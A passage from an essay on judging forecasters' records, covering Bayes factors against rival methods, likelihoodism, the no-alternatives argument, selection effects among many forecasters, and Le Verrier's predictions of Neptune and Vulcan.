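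However, one piece of luck can account for several near misses. Suppose the outcomes are so closely correlated that the six predictions amount to only two independent tests. The Bayes factor for insight over the trend line is then (0.7/0.5)², or about 2, and starting from even odds, the probability of insight is 0.66. The factor for insight over blind guessing falls from about 117,600 to 49, which still makes guessing an unlikely explanation.

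The comparison depends even more on how good the rival method is:

| How often the rival method comes within 25 percent | Bayes factor with six independent tests | Bayes factor with two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 117,600 | 49 |
| 30% | 161 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 |

If nobody has compared the record with a rival forecast, we don't know which row of the table applies. An admirer and a critic can agree about every prediction and result and still disagree by a factor of thousands about how much weight the record deserves.

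A longer record helps less than one might expect. A method that comes close 70 percent of the time will not usually get six out of six. Over 20 independent predictions, we would expect it to succeed about 14 times. That record would favour insight over blind guessing by a factor of about 900 million, but over the trend line by a factor of only about 5, because insight should fail less often than the trend line and the six failures therefore count against it.

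Looking up what the trend line predicted is much more informative than guessing 50 percent, and can be done in an afternoon with old data. If the line missed even one of the six results that the forecaster got right, she cannot simply have been copying it. If it came close on all six, copying it was certain to produce a record this good. Insight could not have made the record more probable, so the Bayes factor in favour of insight over copying is at most 1.

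### Can a record count for something without a rival?

Some philosophers and statisticians, called likelihoodists, think it makes no sense to ask how good a record is until someone names a rival explanation. They rely on the law of likelihood, which the philosopher Ian Hacking formulated in 1965. It holds that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the Bayes factor measures how strongly. For the six forecasts, likelihoodists would accept both Bayes factors, 117,600 and 7.5, and deny that the record also has a strength of its own.

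The statistician Richard Royall defended this position by separating the questions of what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret an observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. The law of likelihood applies only to the last. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* illustrates the difference with a tuberculosis test that is right 99 percent of the time. A positive result is 99 times as probable if the patient has the disease as if she doesn't. But if only one person in 10,000 had tuberculosis, about 99 percent of those who tested positive would not have it.

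Elliott Sober agrees with Royall that a proper test has to compare hypotheses. He objects to significance tests because they can reject a hypothesis without showing which alternative the data favour.

In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018), Mayo argues that comparisons alone are not enough. She uses Royall's own example of a new medical treatment that succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. This result favours a success rate of 80 percent over one of 20 percent by a factor of 4. But 9 out of 17 is about 53 percent, so neither rate fits well, and 50 percent beats 80 percent by a factor of about 22. The same would be true of a forecaster who was right 9 times out of 17. Someone who compared only "excellent" (80 percent) with "terrible" (20 percent) would find evidence that the forecaster was excellent, when the obvious conclusion is that she is right about half the time.

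A rival that fits perfectly is also easy to invent. Royall imagines shuffling an ordinary-looking deck of cards and turning over the ace of diamonds. This was certain to happen if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, so the law of likelihood favours that hypothesis over a normal deck by a factor of 52. If the card had been the four of clubs, the law would have favoured a deck of 52 fours of clubs. Royall accepts that the evidence favours the trick deck, and says we don't believe in it because we thought it very improbable to begin with. Mayo replies that a method tests nothing if it is certain to find evidence against a normal deck even when the deck is normal.

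Hacking later rejected his own law. In one of his examples, an army captures an enemy tank with serial number 2176 and wants to know how many tanks the enemy has made. If the numbers start at 1 and every tank is equally likely to be captured, then under the law the best-supported hypothesis is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks and the army happened to capture the last one.

Likelihoodists can say even less about the six forecasts than these examples suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, they want to compare hypotheses only when the probabilities are completely objective. We could estimate how often trend lines come within 25 percent by testing them on old data. But nobody can look up how often "a method with real insight" would succeed, and 60 or 90 percent would be as reasonable a guess as 70.

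To say how probable it is that a forecaster has insight, Bayesians need the probability of her record if she has none. That probability must cover every way of lacking insight, including ways nobody has thought of. If we assume that a forecaster without insight guesses blindly, the Bayes factor is about 117,600. If we allow a 1 percent chance that such a forecaster follows a trend line, the factor drops to about 750, because the rare trend followers would produce almost all of the good records made without insight. If we think half of them follow trends, it drops to about 15. A single number for "the probability of this record by luck" can therefore rest on an unstated assumption about which rivals exist.

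Bayesians disagree about what to do when someone thinks of a new rival hypothesis. The philosopher John Earman described two options. They can give it some of the probability set aside for unknown hypotheses, or reconsider all the probabilities from the beginning.

Mayo thinks a test can be severe without a complete list of rivals. In Royall's medical example, a treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients. A treatment with a success rate of 20 percent or less would do at least that well at most about 0.3 percent of the time. Mayo concludes that the true rate is above 20 percent, and she doesn't need to say what it is or why the treatment works. She would not conclude that the rate is as high as 80 percent, because a treatment with a lower rate could easily have done this well.

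Her approach suits the six forecasts. If the questions are independent, any method that comes within 25 percent of the outcome at most 60 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of doing so on all six. This holds for every such method, including those nobody has thought of. So we have fairly good evidence that the forecaster's method succeeds more than 60 percent of the time on questions like these, but not that it involves insight, because an unknown simple rule might succeed as often. The evidence is also weaker if the six questions amount to only two independent tests, since a method that succeeds half the time would have a 25 percent chance of passing both.

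### When nobody can find an alternative

Perhaps the lack of a rival is a reason for confidence. Physicists have sometimes argued this way about string theory, whose distinctive predictions are far beyond what present experiments can test. They trust it partly because a long search has found no other theory that meets the same requirements.

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that this reasoning can be valid. The number of possible alternatives to a theory is unknown. If there are few, scientists are more likely to search and find none, and the theory they already have is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. A failed search therefore makes it more probable that alternatives are few, which makes the theory more probable. The proof works even for a sceptic who thinks there may be infinitely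 many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

The proof doesn't show how much more probable the theory becomes. Scientists might also fail to find an alternative because the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues admit that a failed search may support this explanation more than it supports the theory.

An invented example shows how the two explanations compete. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many, and has a 90 percent chance of being right if there are none and a 10 percent chance if there are many. The problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. If there are no alternatives, the search for alternatives is bound to fail. If there are many, it fails 10 percent of the time when the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time when it is hard. After a failed search, the probability that the theory is right and the probability that the problem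 is hard both rise from 50 to about 63 percent.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If we had given "no alternatives" only a 5 percent chance, the failed search would raise the theory's probability from 14 to about 18 percent. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the argument makes a significant difference only if the starting probabilities are implausible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

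The proof assumes that the number of alternatives is unrelated to how hard the problem is, but Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general version without this assumption. van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the proof begs the question against empiricists, who think that only observations of what a theory describes can support it.

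Two older objections concern the alternatives that nobody has found. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that our best theory may be the best of a bad lot. Choosing carefully among the available theories doesn't help if the true one isn't among them. Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories their successors accepted. The astronomers who searched for Vulcan, for example, could not consider general relativity, because Einstein had not yet thought of it. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks this problem of unconceived alternatives reveals more about science than the familiar complaint that past theories turned out to be false.

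The argument does sometimes seem to have worked. Dawid and colleagues describe how particle physicists came to believe in the 1980s that only a Higgs mechanism could account for their data. This made them confident that the Large Hadron Collider would find something of the kind, though they did not trust any specific model. The collider found a Higgs particle in 2012.

Dawid does not accept every argument of this form. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) studied the defenders of MOND, a modified version of Newton's dynamics that competes with the standard model of cosmology. They found the defenders' no-alternatives argument unconvincing because it isn't sufficiently grounded in what we know. It uses standards of falsifiability or explanation to decide what counts as an alternative, and strict enough standards could rule out every alternative to any theory.

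For a forecaster's record, the argument works only if somebody has looked for a rival. If a critic tries every simple rule she can think of and none matches the six forecasts, that is some evidence that matching them took insight. If nobody has tried, no rival would be known whether or not good ones exist, so the Bayes factor is 1. Forecasters have less excuse than string theorists for not looking, because a trend line is much easier to construct than a theory of physics.

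In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged his critics to write an equally detailed story of their own. If many capable people had tried then and done much worse, his record would be more impressive. But few people write year-by-year histories of the future, so a shortage of good rivals may mean only that hardly anyone tried.

Dawid and colleagues also sketch an argument from track records. If many theories could account for the existing data, scientists would have to be lucky to pick one that also predicts new data correctly. Repeated success by theories of a certain kind therefore suggests that there were few alternatives to choose from, and the same may be true of the next theory of that kind. The argument is much weaker for near misses, because many theories may come within 25 percent of a result even if only a few predict it exactly.

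### What we can conclude without a comparison

A record can rule out blind guessing without being compared with a rival forecast, as the six forecasts did even when they amounted to only two tests. That is useful to know about a stranger, but few people suspect a serious forecaster of guessing blindly; they are more likely to suspect that she predicted what everyone expected.

Some records can show that forecasts were informative even without a rival forecast. Köppen could see this in Finley's record because tornadoes followed Finley's warnings about 33 times as often as they followed his "no tornado" forecasts. This comparison is possible only if the forecaster gives different answers to similar questions. It cannot be made for someone who publishes a list of things that will happen and never says what won't. Köppen's test also could not show that Finley had studied the weather any better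 than his neighbours. Hazen pointed out that tornadoes were very likely on about 50 special days a year, and anyone who could recognise those days might have produced a similar pattern.

Without a comparison, a forecaster can also look worse than she is. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 72 were false alarms, but his warnings were still right about 15 times as often as random ones would have been. A futurist who gets a third of her predictions right may likewise be very good or very bad, depending on how hard the questions were.

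If a forecaster has come within 25 percent by following a trend, and the trend continues, her next forecast will probably be about as good as her earlier ones, whether or not she has insight. The lack of a comparison with the trend line matters most when she predicts that the trend will break. Suppose such a prediction has a 60 percent chance of coming true if she has insight and a 10 percent chance if she has only been following the trend. If we considered these two possibilities equally likely before seeing her record, we would give the prediction a 35 percent chance. Six independent successes would raise this to 54 percent, and six successes that amount to only two independent tests would raise it to 43 percent. If the trend line turned out to succeed as often as a method with insight, her record would leave the chance at 35 percent.

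## Luck and selection among many forecasters

The six forecasts within 25 percent came from a forecaster we had already decided to examine. More often, we hear about a record because somebody noticed it was good. Alexander told his readers about Kokotajlo's 2021 essay in 2025, after much of it had come true. He would have had little reason to mention an essay that turned out badly wrong.

Suppose 200 people each make six predictions, and each prediction has an even chance of coming close by luck. Each person has a (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64, chance of coming close all six times, so on average about three of the 200 will do it. The chance that at least one will is 1 − (63/64)²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent.

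If we name one of the 200 forecasters beforehand and she comes close all six times, the Bayes factor in favour of her having insight can be as high as 64. If we hear only that someone in the group did it, we learn almost nothing about whether anyone in the group has insight, because this would happen 96 percent of the time even if all 200 were guessing. The Bayes factor is then at most 1/0.96, or about 1.04.

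We might still want to know whether a particular person with a perfect record has real insight. Say two of the 200 do, and come close 90 percent of the time. On average, about one of these two will get all six, along with about three lucky guessers, so someone with a perfect record has about one chance in four of having insight. Now suppose we had read one forecaster's reasoning before the results came in and given her a 20 percent chance of having insight. If she got all six, we should raise that to about 89 percent. Her chance is higher than that of others with the same record because we had a reason to single her out before we knew how she would do.

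### Correct extreme calls and poor forecasters

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued that the forecasters who are more likely to have a spectacular lucky success are often the worst ones. They supported this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the records of professional economists.

The model depends on extreme outcomes, such as hit products, being rare. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who use all the available information seldom predict such outcomes, while people who rely on intuition overreact to signals and predict them more often. The intuitive forecasters therefore get more of the extreme outcomes right, although their overall record is worse.

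In an invented example, five of 100 new products will become hits. Test audiences love four of the five hits, but they also love 19 of the 95 flops. A careful forecaster calculates that a product audiences love has only a 4 in 23 chance of becoming a hit, so she predicts that every product will flop. She makes five mistakes. An overreacting forecaster predicts a hit for every product audiences love. He makes 20 mistakes but correctly predicts four hits, and a magazine looking for someone who foresaw one of them would probably interview him. Fang warned that "a procession of cranks" might win "forecaster of the year" awards.

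In the laboratory experiments, people whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors, according to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), an interview with Denrell in the *Harvard Business Review*. Others tended to remember them for their successes. Denrell said that personality seemed to explain the wild predictions in the laboratory, but that forecasters elsewhere may also make them to get attention, as sports pundits on television do.

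Denrell and Fang took their professional data from a *Wall Street Journal* survey that regularly asked about 50 economists to predict inflation, interest rates and other figures. Keohane (2011) reports in *That guy who called the big one?* that they studied forecasts from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted an outcome as extreme if it was 20 percent above or below the average prediction. The analyst who correctly called the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, "had, by far, the worst forecasting record." His forecasts differed from the actual results by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the other economists. The economists who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall.

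Sung Won Sohn, one of the survey's winners, had visited a California company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He decided that people must have money to spend and raised his forecasts for growth and inflation when most economists expected both to weaken. He was right and took first place. In the two previous surveys he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Sohn had another success later, when The Wall Street Journal congratulated him and four other economists on their forecasts from January 2024. But a forecaster ranked at random each year would, on average, finish in the top five out of 55 once or twice in 19 years. We would need Sohn's results from the years in between to tell whether he had become a good forecaster.

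### When a bold success deserves credit

Denrell said in the interview that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all." This seems to contradict Popper and Meehl, who gave the most credit to risky predictions that succeeded. We can check whether it does by adding a forecaster with real insight to the example.

| Forecaster | Hits predicted | Flops mistaken for hits | Total mistakes |
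|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Overreacting | 4 | 19 | 20 |
| Insightful | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose 60 percent of forecasters are careful, 30 percent overreact and 10 percent have insight. A product becomes a hit, and we look for someone who predicted it. This person cannot be one of the careful forecasters, so the chance that they have insight rises from 10 to 25 percent, and the chance that they overreact rises from 30 to 75 percent. The success is evidence of both insight and poor judgment. We would expect about 9 mistakes per 100 products from a forecaster picked at random, but about 15 from the person who predicted the hit.

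The success does make insight more probable, so Denrell overstates his case. But he is right that the success can be a reason to expect worse forecasts.

The result is different if we choose a forecaster first and wait for their next bold call. An overreacting forecaster's bold calls come true 4 times in 23, and an insightful forecaster's 4 times in 5. A success therefore favours insight over overreaction by a factor of about 4.6. When we started with the hit and looked for someone who had predicted it, the factor was 1, because both kinds of forecaster predict 80 percent of hits. A failed call has a factor of about 0.24, so it almost cancels one success.

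Meehl's principle suits theories because a theory fixes its own predictions. Einstein could not choose a bolder number for the bending of starlight. A person, however, can choose to make a new bold claim every year. Someone who predicts a recession every year is certain to have predicted the next one, with or without insight, so the Bayes factor for that success is 1, however much the recession surprises everyone else. To apply Meehl's principle to a person, we have to ask how probable the success was given that person's habits.

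The contrast between theories and people is a matter of degree. If a theory's supporters publish many versions with different predictions, one version's success is less impressive. A forecaster who derives a bold claim from a published method is more like Einstein, because other people can apply the method to other questions and see how often it fails.

### Objections to the study

A post on the traders' blog Daily Speculations criticized the study for using only three years of old data and an unfamiliar measure of success. The measure was the share of extreme outcomes for which an economist had also made an extreme forecast, and it had a correlation of 0.53 with the economist's average error. The post argued that some correlation would arise by chance. This is true because an economist whose forecasts are often far from the average will predict more extreme outcomes and also make larger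 errors when wrong.

However, that is close to what Denrell and Fang argued, and Denrell called the result obvious "once you really think it through." The data also show that, in this group, the bold economists did not have enough insight to make up for their boldness. The short period is a more serious problem, because many of the forecasts were about the same few years of the American economy.

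The study's definition of "extreme" is also weak. If the average inflation forecast is 2 percent, a forecast of 2.5 percent counts as extreme. Few people would call someone a prophet for predicting that, so the study is less informative about people who foresee a financial crisis.

Economists may also make bold forecasts for reasons other than poor judgment. Denrell chose this survey because he thought its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004), which studies the same survey, cites work suggesting that professionals may have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than they would if they cared only about accuracy. *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel* (Houck) describes Owen Lamont's finding that forecasters often moved further from the consensus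 as they became older and more established. A bold forecast may be a sensible gamble for an economist who wants to stand out, but it is still a poor guide for readers, who see only the published forecast.

Counting mistakes equally can also be misleading. If an investor gains $10 million from each hit and loses $1 million on each flop, following the overreacting forecaster in the example gains $40 million and loses $19 million. Following the careful forecaster earns nothing. Denrell accepted that one hit could bring huge gains but thought that people who relied heavily on whoever predicted it would probably not come out ahead. But that depends on the size of the gains, and in this example the overreacting forecaster is worth following if a hit gains at least five times as much as a flop loses.

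The results may not carry over to other fields. Denrell said that luck matters much more in trading stocks than in a 100-metre race, where nobody reaches the Olympic final without skill. Bias in the consensus also matters. If most people underestimate a trend year after year, a forecaster who habitually predicts rapid change will be more accurate. Todd found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated recent AI progress, so bold forecasts about AI may have hurt accuracy less than bold forecasts about inflation. But a forecaster who habitually predicts rapid change would give no warning of a slowdown.

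The original argument is stronger for individual new technologies. *Predicting a hit*, an online summary of the study, points out that few emerging technologies displace existing ones. A company that ignores one that does may look slow afterwards, even if its decision was reasonable given what it knew.

### Allowing for selection

One remedy is to look at a forecaster's whole record. If someone makes 20 predictions that each have an even chance of coming close, there is a 98 percent chance that at least six will, so a list of their six best is almost no evidence of insight.

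A list of failures can be just as selective. Keohane discusses the economist Nouriel Roubini, who warned in 2006 of a coming housing bust and a nasty recession. Roubini later predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel throughout 2009, but it ended the year at almost $80. He also predicted that the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115. Keohane was looking for bad misses like these, and anyone who forecasts often will have some.

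Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated what happens when people check forecasts only after extreme events. Each of 10,000 outcomes combined a predictable part with pure chance. A skilled forecaster who knew the predictable part missed by 0.64 on average. An "extremist" who also knew it but always added 2.5 missed by 2.51. For the largest 5 percent of outcomes, however, the extremist missed by 1.16 and the skilled forecaster by 1.35, so someone who graded only those cases would prefer the extremist, whose average error across all outcomes was nearly four times as large.

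*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their predicted value. Its example is a supermarket that predicts how many of each item it will sell. On any day, some items will not sell at all, and their forecasts will all have been too high, because no forecast can be below zero. The day's best sellers will mostly have sold more than predicted. Both errors appear even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. A fair test is to take all the items with predicted sales of about 10 and check whether they sold about 10 on average. For probability forecasts, this is the ordinary check of calibration.

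Another remedy is to name the successful forecasters, then test them on new questions. If the three lucky people among the 200 each made six more predictions, the chance that any of them would come close all six times would be about 5 percent. The superforecasters, the top 2 percent in a forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to run called the Good Judgment Project, passed a test of this kind. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) reports that about 70 percent of them kept their status the following year. If success had been pure luck, only about 2 percent would have. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next among all the forecasters.

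Fame can complicate such a test by giving a forecaster better information or making them overconfident. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2023) showed in *Underdogs and one-hit wonders* that when early success makes later success easier, succeeding after a failure is sometimes a better sign of ability than succeeding twice.

If we cannot wait for new results, we can allow for the number of forecasters. A simple method is to take the probability of achieving the record by luck and multiply it by the number of people who might have achieved it. For six successes in a row among 200 people, this gives 200/64, which is more than 1, so we should not be surprised to see such a record. For twelve in a row, it gives 200/4,096, or about 5 percent. If the 200 people fall into ten groups of 20 and everyone in a group makes the same predictions, there are only ten independent attempts, and the chance that any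 group gets six in a row is about 15 percent. But if one does, 20 people will have perfect records, and their agreement will not be independent evidence.

Remembering that successes are selected is not enough to correct for it. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and asked them to bet on a new company. The examples affected people's beliefs even though they recognised the examples were biased.

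The relevant number for Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is how many people made forecasts that would have become well known if they had come true. Nobody has counted them, but if we include only year-by-year stories like his, there may have been closer to 20 than 200. With 20 forecasters, the chance that at least one would come close six times in a row by luck is 27 percent. The number of forecasters would be much larger if it included everyone who posted shorter predictions about AI, since an unusually accurate list of those might also have become famous.

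## Whether past accuracy carries over to a new kind of forecast

Even if a forecaster's record passes all these checks and we are nearly certain it was not luck, the argument from the record still needs its third premise, that the same insight applies to the new question. Urbain Le Verrier had an excellent record by 1859, when he returned to the orbit of Mercury. He tried the kind of explanation that had led to the discovery of Neptune, and astronomers went looking for a planet that does not exist.

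### The right place and the wrong orbit

Le Verrier predicted when Mercury would begin to cross the face of the Sun in May 1845, the year before he predicted Neptune. He was off by 18 seconds, while the rival forecast in the Berlin tables was off by 77, according to Laskar (2017), *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*.

In 1846 he predicted Neptune's direction to within 52 arc minutes, just under a degree. He did much worse on its orbit and mass, as figures from Laskar and from Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*, show. (An astronomical unit, or AU, is the Earth's average distance from the Sun.)

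| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun | 36.2 AU | 30.1 AU |
| Time to complete an orbit | 217 years | 165 years |
| Eccentricity (0 is a circle) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass, as a fraction of the Sun's | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

He had also stated limits for the average distance, 35.04 to 37.90 AU, and Neptune was well outside them.

In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce announced that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had calculated, and that finding it had been a "happy accident." Harvard's president thought this so improbable that he asked Peirce to suppress it. Peirce answered that an error in his own calculations was even more improbable (Kent 2011, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*). He had good reason to distinguish the two planets, because Neptune takes almost twice as long as Uranus to orbit the Sun, and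 Le Verrier's planet, with an orbit of 217 years, would disturb Uranus in a different pattern. But after working out Neptune's mass from the motion of its moon, Peirce agreed that Neptune did account for the path of Uranus.

Le Verrier replied to his critics in 1848 that his method was bound to find the planet's direction more precisely than its distance. Nothing could have made up for a wrong direction, but he could put the planet too far away and still get nearly the same pull on Uranus by making it heavier, as he had done. Laskar points out that the main disturbances depend on the planet's mass divided by the cube of its distance. Le Verrier's planet was about 2.1 times as heavy as Neptune and 1.2 times as far away, so by this measure its effect was only about 20 percent too strong.

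Le Verrier also had some luck. In June 1846 he had allowed for an error of about 10 degrees, so he could not have counted on coming within 1 degree. A random guess would fall within 10 degrees about one time in 18, which is a fairer measure of the skill he had claimed in advance than the one in 180 calculated earlier.

The discovery of Pluto is better described as a happy accident. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) describes how Percival Lowell inferred a "Planet X" of about seven Earth masses from small remaining irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto in roughly the expected part of the sky. But Pluto has about 1/3,200 of the predicted mass, far too little to disturb Uranus noticeably. The irregularities disappeared when astronomers revised their estimate of Neptune's mass by half a percent after Voyager 2 flew past it.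 Lowell and Le Verrier both came close on position, so only the planets' masses showed that Neptune could explain the irregularities Le Verrier studied and that Pluto could not explain Lowell's.

### What a careful observer should have believed in 1859

The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. According to Levenson (2016), in *What Ever Happened to Planet Vulcan*, Le Verrier put this movement at 565 arc seconds per century. The pull of the known planets explained 526.7, which left about 38 unexplained. A Venus one-tenth heavier would have accounted for the difference, but it would also have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis more than observations allowed. Le Verrier concluded that some unknown cause was at work, possibly a planet inside Mercury's orbit. Because nobody had seen such a planet cross the Sun, he also suggested a swarm of smaller bodies.

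Le Verrier's success with Neptune was a good reason to take his prediction of a planet inside Mercury's orbit seriously, but the two problems differed in ways that people could have noticed at the time. He had worked out where to look for Neptune from the irregularities in Uranus's orbit. From Mercury's irregularities he could work out only a combination of mass and distance, so a heavy planet close to the Sun or a lighter one further out would explain them equally well, and he had no predicted position for either. A dim planet beyond Uranus was also easy to miss, whereas one inside Mercury's orbit ought to cross the Sun's face fairly often, and astronomers had been watching the Sun for decades. Finally, Neptune had confirmed Newton's law far from the Sun, where gravity is weak, but Mercury is the planet closest to the Sun, where any fault in the law was most likely to show.

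A rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate. If every success rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of another success is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). Le Verrier had used a planet to explain an irregular orbit only once before, and he had been right, so the rule gives 2/3. The remaining 1/3 covers every other explanation, including a swarm of small bodies and an error in Newton's law. If a real planet would have had only a 40 percent chance of escaping notice until 1859, its probability falls to (2/3 × 0.4)/(2/3 × 0.4 + 1/3), or about 44 percent. A careful observer would have thought the search well worth making without being confident that it would find a planet.

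That observer should have been much more confident about the 38 arc seconds. Le Verrier's skill at calculating orbits did carry over to the new problem. The gap was real, though the modern figure is 43, and Einstein used it to test general relativity in 1915.

In practice, Neptune's discovery persuaded people of much more than this. The amateur astronomer Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier in December 1859 that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier travelled to question him, believed him, and announced the sighting within days. Another astronomer said he had been studying the Sun at the same moment with a stronger telescope and had seen nothing. In 1876 *The New York Times* cited Neptune as a reason to trust Le Verrier and declared, "Vulcan exists." Le Verrier had suggested that the planet might cross the Sun on October 2 or 3 of that year, but nobody saw it. Astronomers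 kept looking during eclipses until 1908. If all the later searches together had a 5 percent chance of missing a real planet, our 44 percent probability should have dropped to about 4 percent.

Batygin and colleagues, who are themselves proposing an undiscovered planet, note that Neptune is still the only planet in the solar system found by this method. W. H. Pickering alone predicted seven other planets between 1909 and 1932. An observer in 1859 could not have known about these later failures, which is one reason to be cautious about a record with a single success.

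### A rule that worked for Uranus and Ceres

Le Verrier's error about Neptune's distance came partly from trusting another record of near misses. The Titius–Bode rule, named after two eighteenth-century German astronomers, gives the planets' average distances in AU:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

Here n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. The rule puts Mercury at 0.4 AU. It fitted the six planets then known, but no known planet was at n = 3, between Mars and Jupiter. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2 AU, where the rule gave 19.6. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, in the empty place at 2.77 AU, where the rule gave 2.8.

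After the Titius-Bode rule predicted two distances to within about 2 percent, astronomers began using it in their calculations. Le Verrier started by assuming that the new planet was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, close to the rule's prediction. His calculations reduced the distance from 38 to 36 AU, but Neptune's actual distance is 30 AU. The rule gives 38.8 AU, an error of 29 percent.

Simpler rules would have predicted the earlier discoveries just as well. Doubling Saturn's distance gives 19.2 AU, which is where Uranus is. The proportional midpoint between Mars and Jupiter (the square root of the product of their distances) is 2.8 AU, about where Ceres is. So the two successes were evidence that planets are spaced fairly regularly, but hardly any evidence for this particular formula.

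Two statisticians later disagreed about the rule for a similar reason. In 1969 I. J. Good compared it with the hypothesis that planets lie at random distances on a logarithmic scale, on which 1 to 2 AU is as wide as 10 to 20. He found that the data favoured a real law by a factor of 300 to 700. In 1971 Bradley Efron repeated the calculation with a different alternative hypothesis, in which each gap between planets is larger than the one before, and the factor fell to 8/5. Someone who began with even odds would end up more than 99 percent sure of the rule on Good's analysis and about 62 percent sure on Efron's.

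Hayes and Tremaine, in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, object that Efron had no physical reason for his rival and chose it because it resembled the rule. They generated planetary systems at random and discarded those whose planets were too close together to be stable. The remaining systems fitted rules of the Titius–Bode type about as well as ours does. Ours did better when they allowed every system a gap and up to three ignored planets, but people had originally chosen those exceptions to suit our solar system. DasGupta, in *Mendeléeff, Bode, and precognition*, reports that he and Jim Zidek tried fitting a Bode-type formula to short sequences of numbers, and it worked very well for some that did not jump around.

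If stability explains the regular spacing, the rule's early record was not pure luck. An astronomer in 1846 could reasonably have expected the next planet to be much further out than Uranus. But stability requires only that planets keep a certain distance from each other, so nobody had good reason to expect the next distance to be almost exactly double.

### Which parts of a theory earned the credit

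Philosophers argue about a more general version of this problem. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed theories that were successful in their time but that we now consider false. One was the caloric theory, in which heat is a fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones. Another held that light is a wave in the ether, an invisible substance that fills all space. Laudan argued that success is not a reliable sign of truth, because false theories have so often been successful.

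Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied that only the claims responsible for a theory's success should get credit for it, a view called selective realism. In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher separated a theory's "working" claims from those that scientists believed but did not need. In *Scientific Realism* (1999), Psillos proposed that a claim earns credit if scientists could not have derived the successful prediction without it and no reasonable alternative could have taken its place.

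The speed of sound is one of Psillos's examples. Newton's calculation was about 15 percent too low. Laplace corrected it by recognising that a sound wave warms the air it compresses and the heat has no time to escape. He thought of heat as a fluid called caloric. Psillos argues that the correction would have worked whatever heat was, so caloric deserves no credit for it and the later rejection of caloric is not a problem for realists. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang thinks Laplace relied on caloric more than Psillos allows.

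This test gives a sensible result for Neptune. Newton's law and the assumption of an unseen planet get credit for the prediction, because Le Verrier could not have made it without them. The Titius–Bode distance gets none, because he could have started with a somewhat smaller distance and placed the planet in nearly the same direction.

Kyle Stanford objects that realists usually decide which claims were responsible for a theory's success after they know which ones survived. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, thought the ether was indispensable. If people can identify the responsible claims only with hindsight, the method doesn't help us judge a new prediction. This is a strong objection to some of the historical cases, but we can often apply the test in advance by removing or changing each assumption in turn and checking whether the old prediction still follows. Le Verrier's critics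 could have done this in 1847 with the distance he assumed for Neptune.

A harder problem is that an assumption responsible for one successful prediction can fail in the next case. Newton's law of gravity was accurate enough to find Neptune in 1846, but it could not fully account for Mercury's orbit. We can use selective realism to identify which assumptions deserve credit, but we still have to ask how far beyond the old cases they hold.

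A reader can apply the same approach to forecasts about society and technology by listing the assumptions that produced a forecaster's earlier successes and checking which of them the new forecast uses. For example, Kokotajlo was right that AI agents would arrive but wrong about how they would be trained, so his success with agents would be a poor reason to trust a new forecast that depended mainly on how companies train their models.

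### Correcting a forecast for wrong inputs

Climate scientists have tried to separate the parts of old forecasts in this way. A climate model predicts how much the Earth will warm if greenhouse gases and other influences change by a given amount. To predict the temperature in a particular year, its users must also assume how those influences will change, which depends on economics and politics as well as physics.

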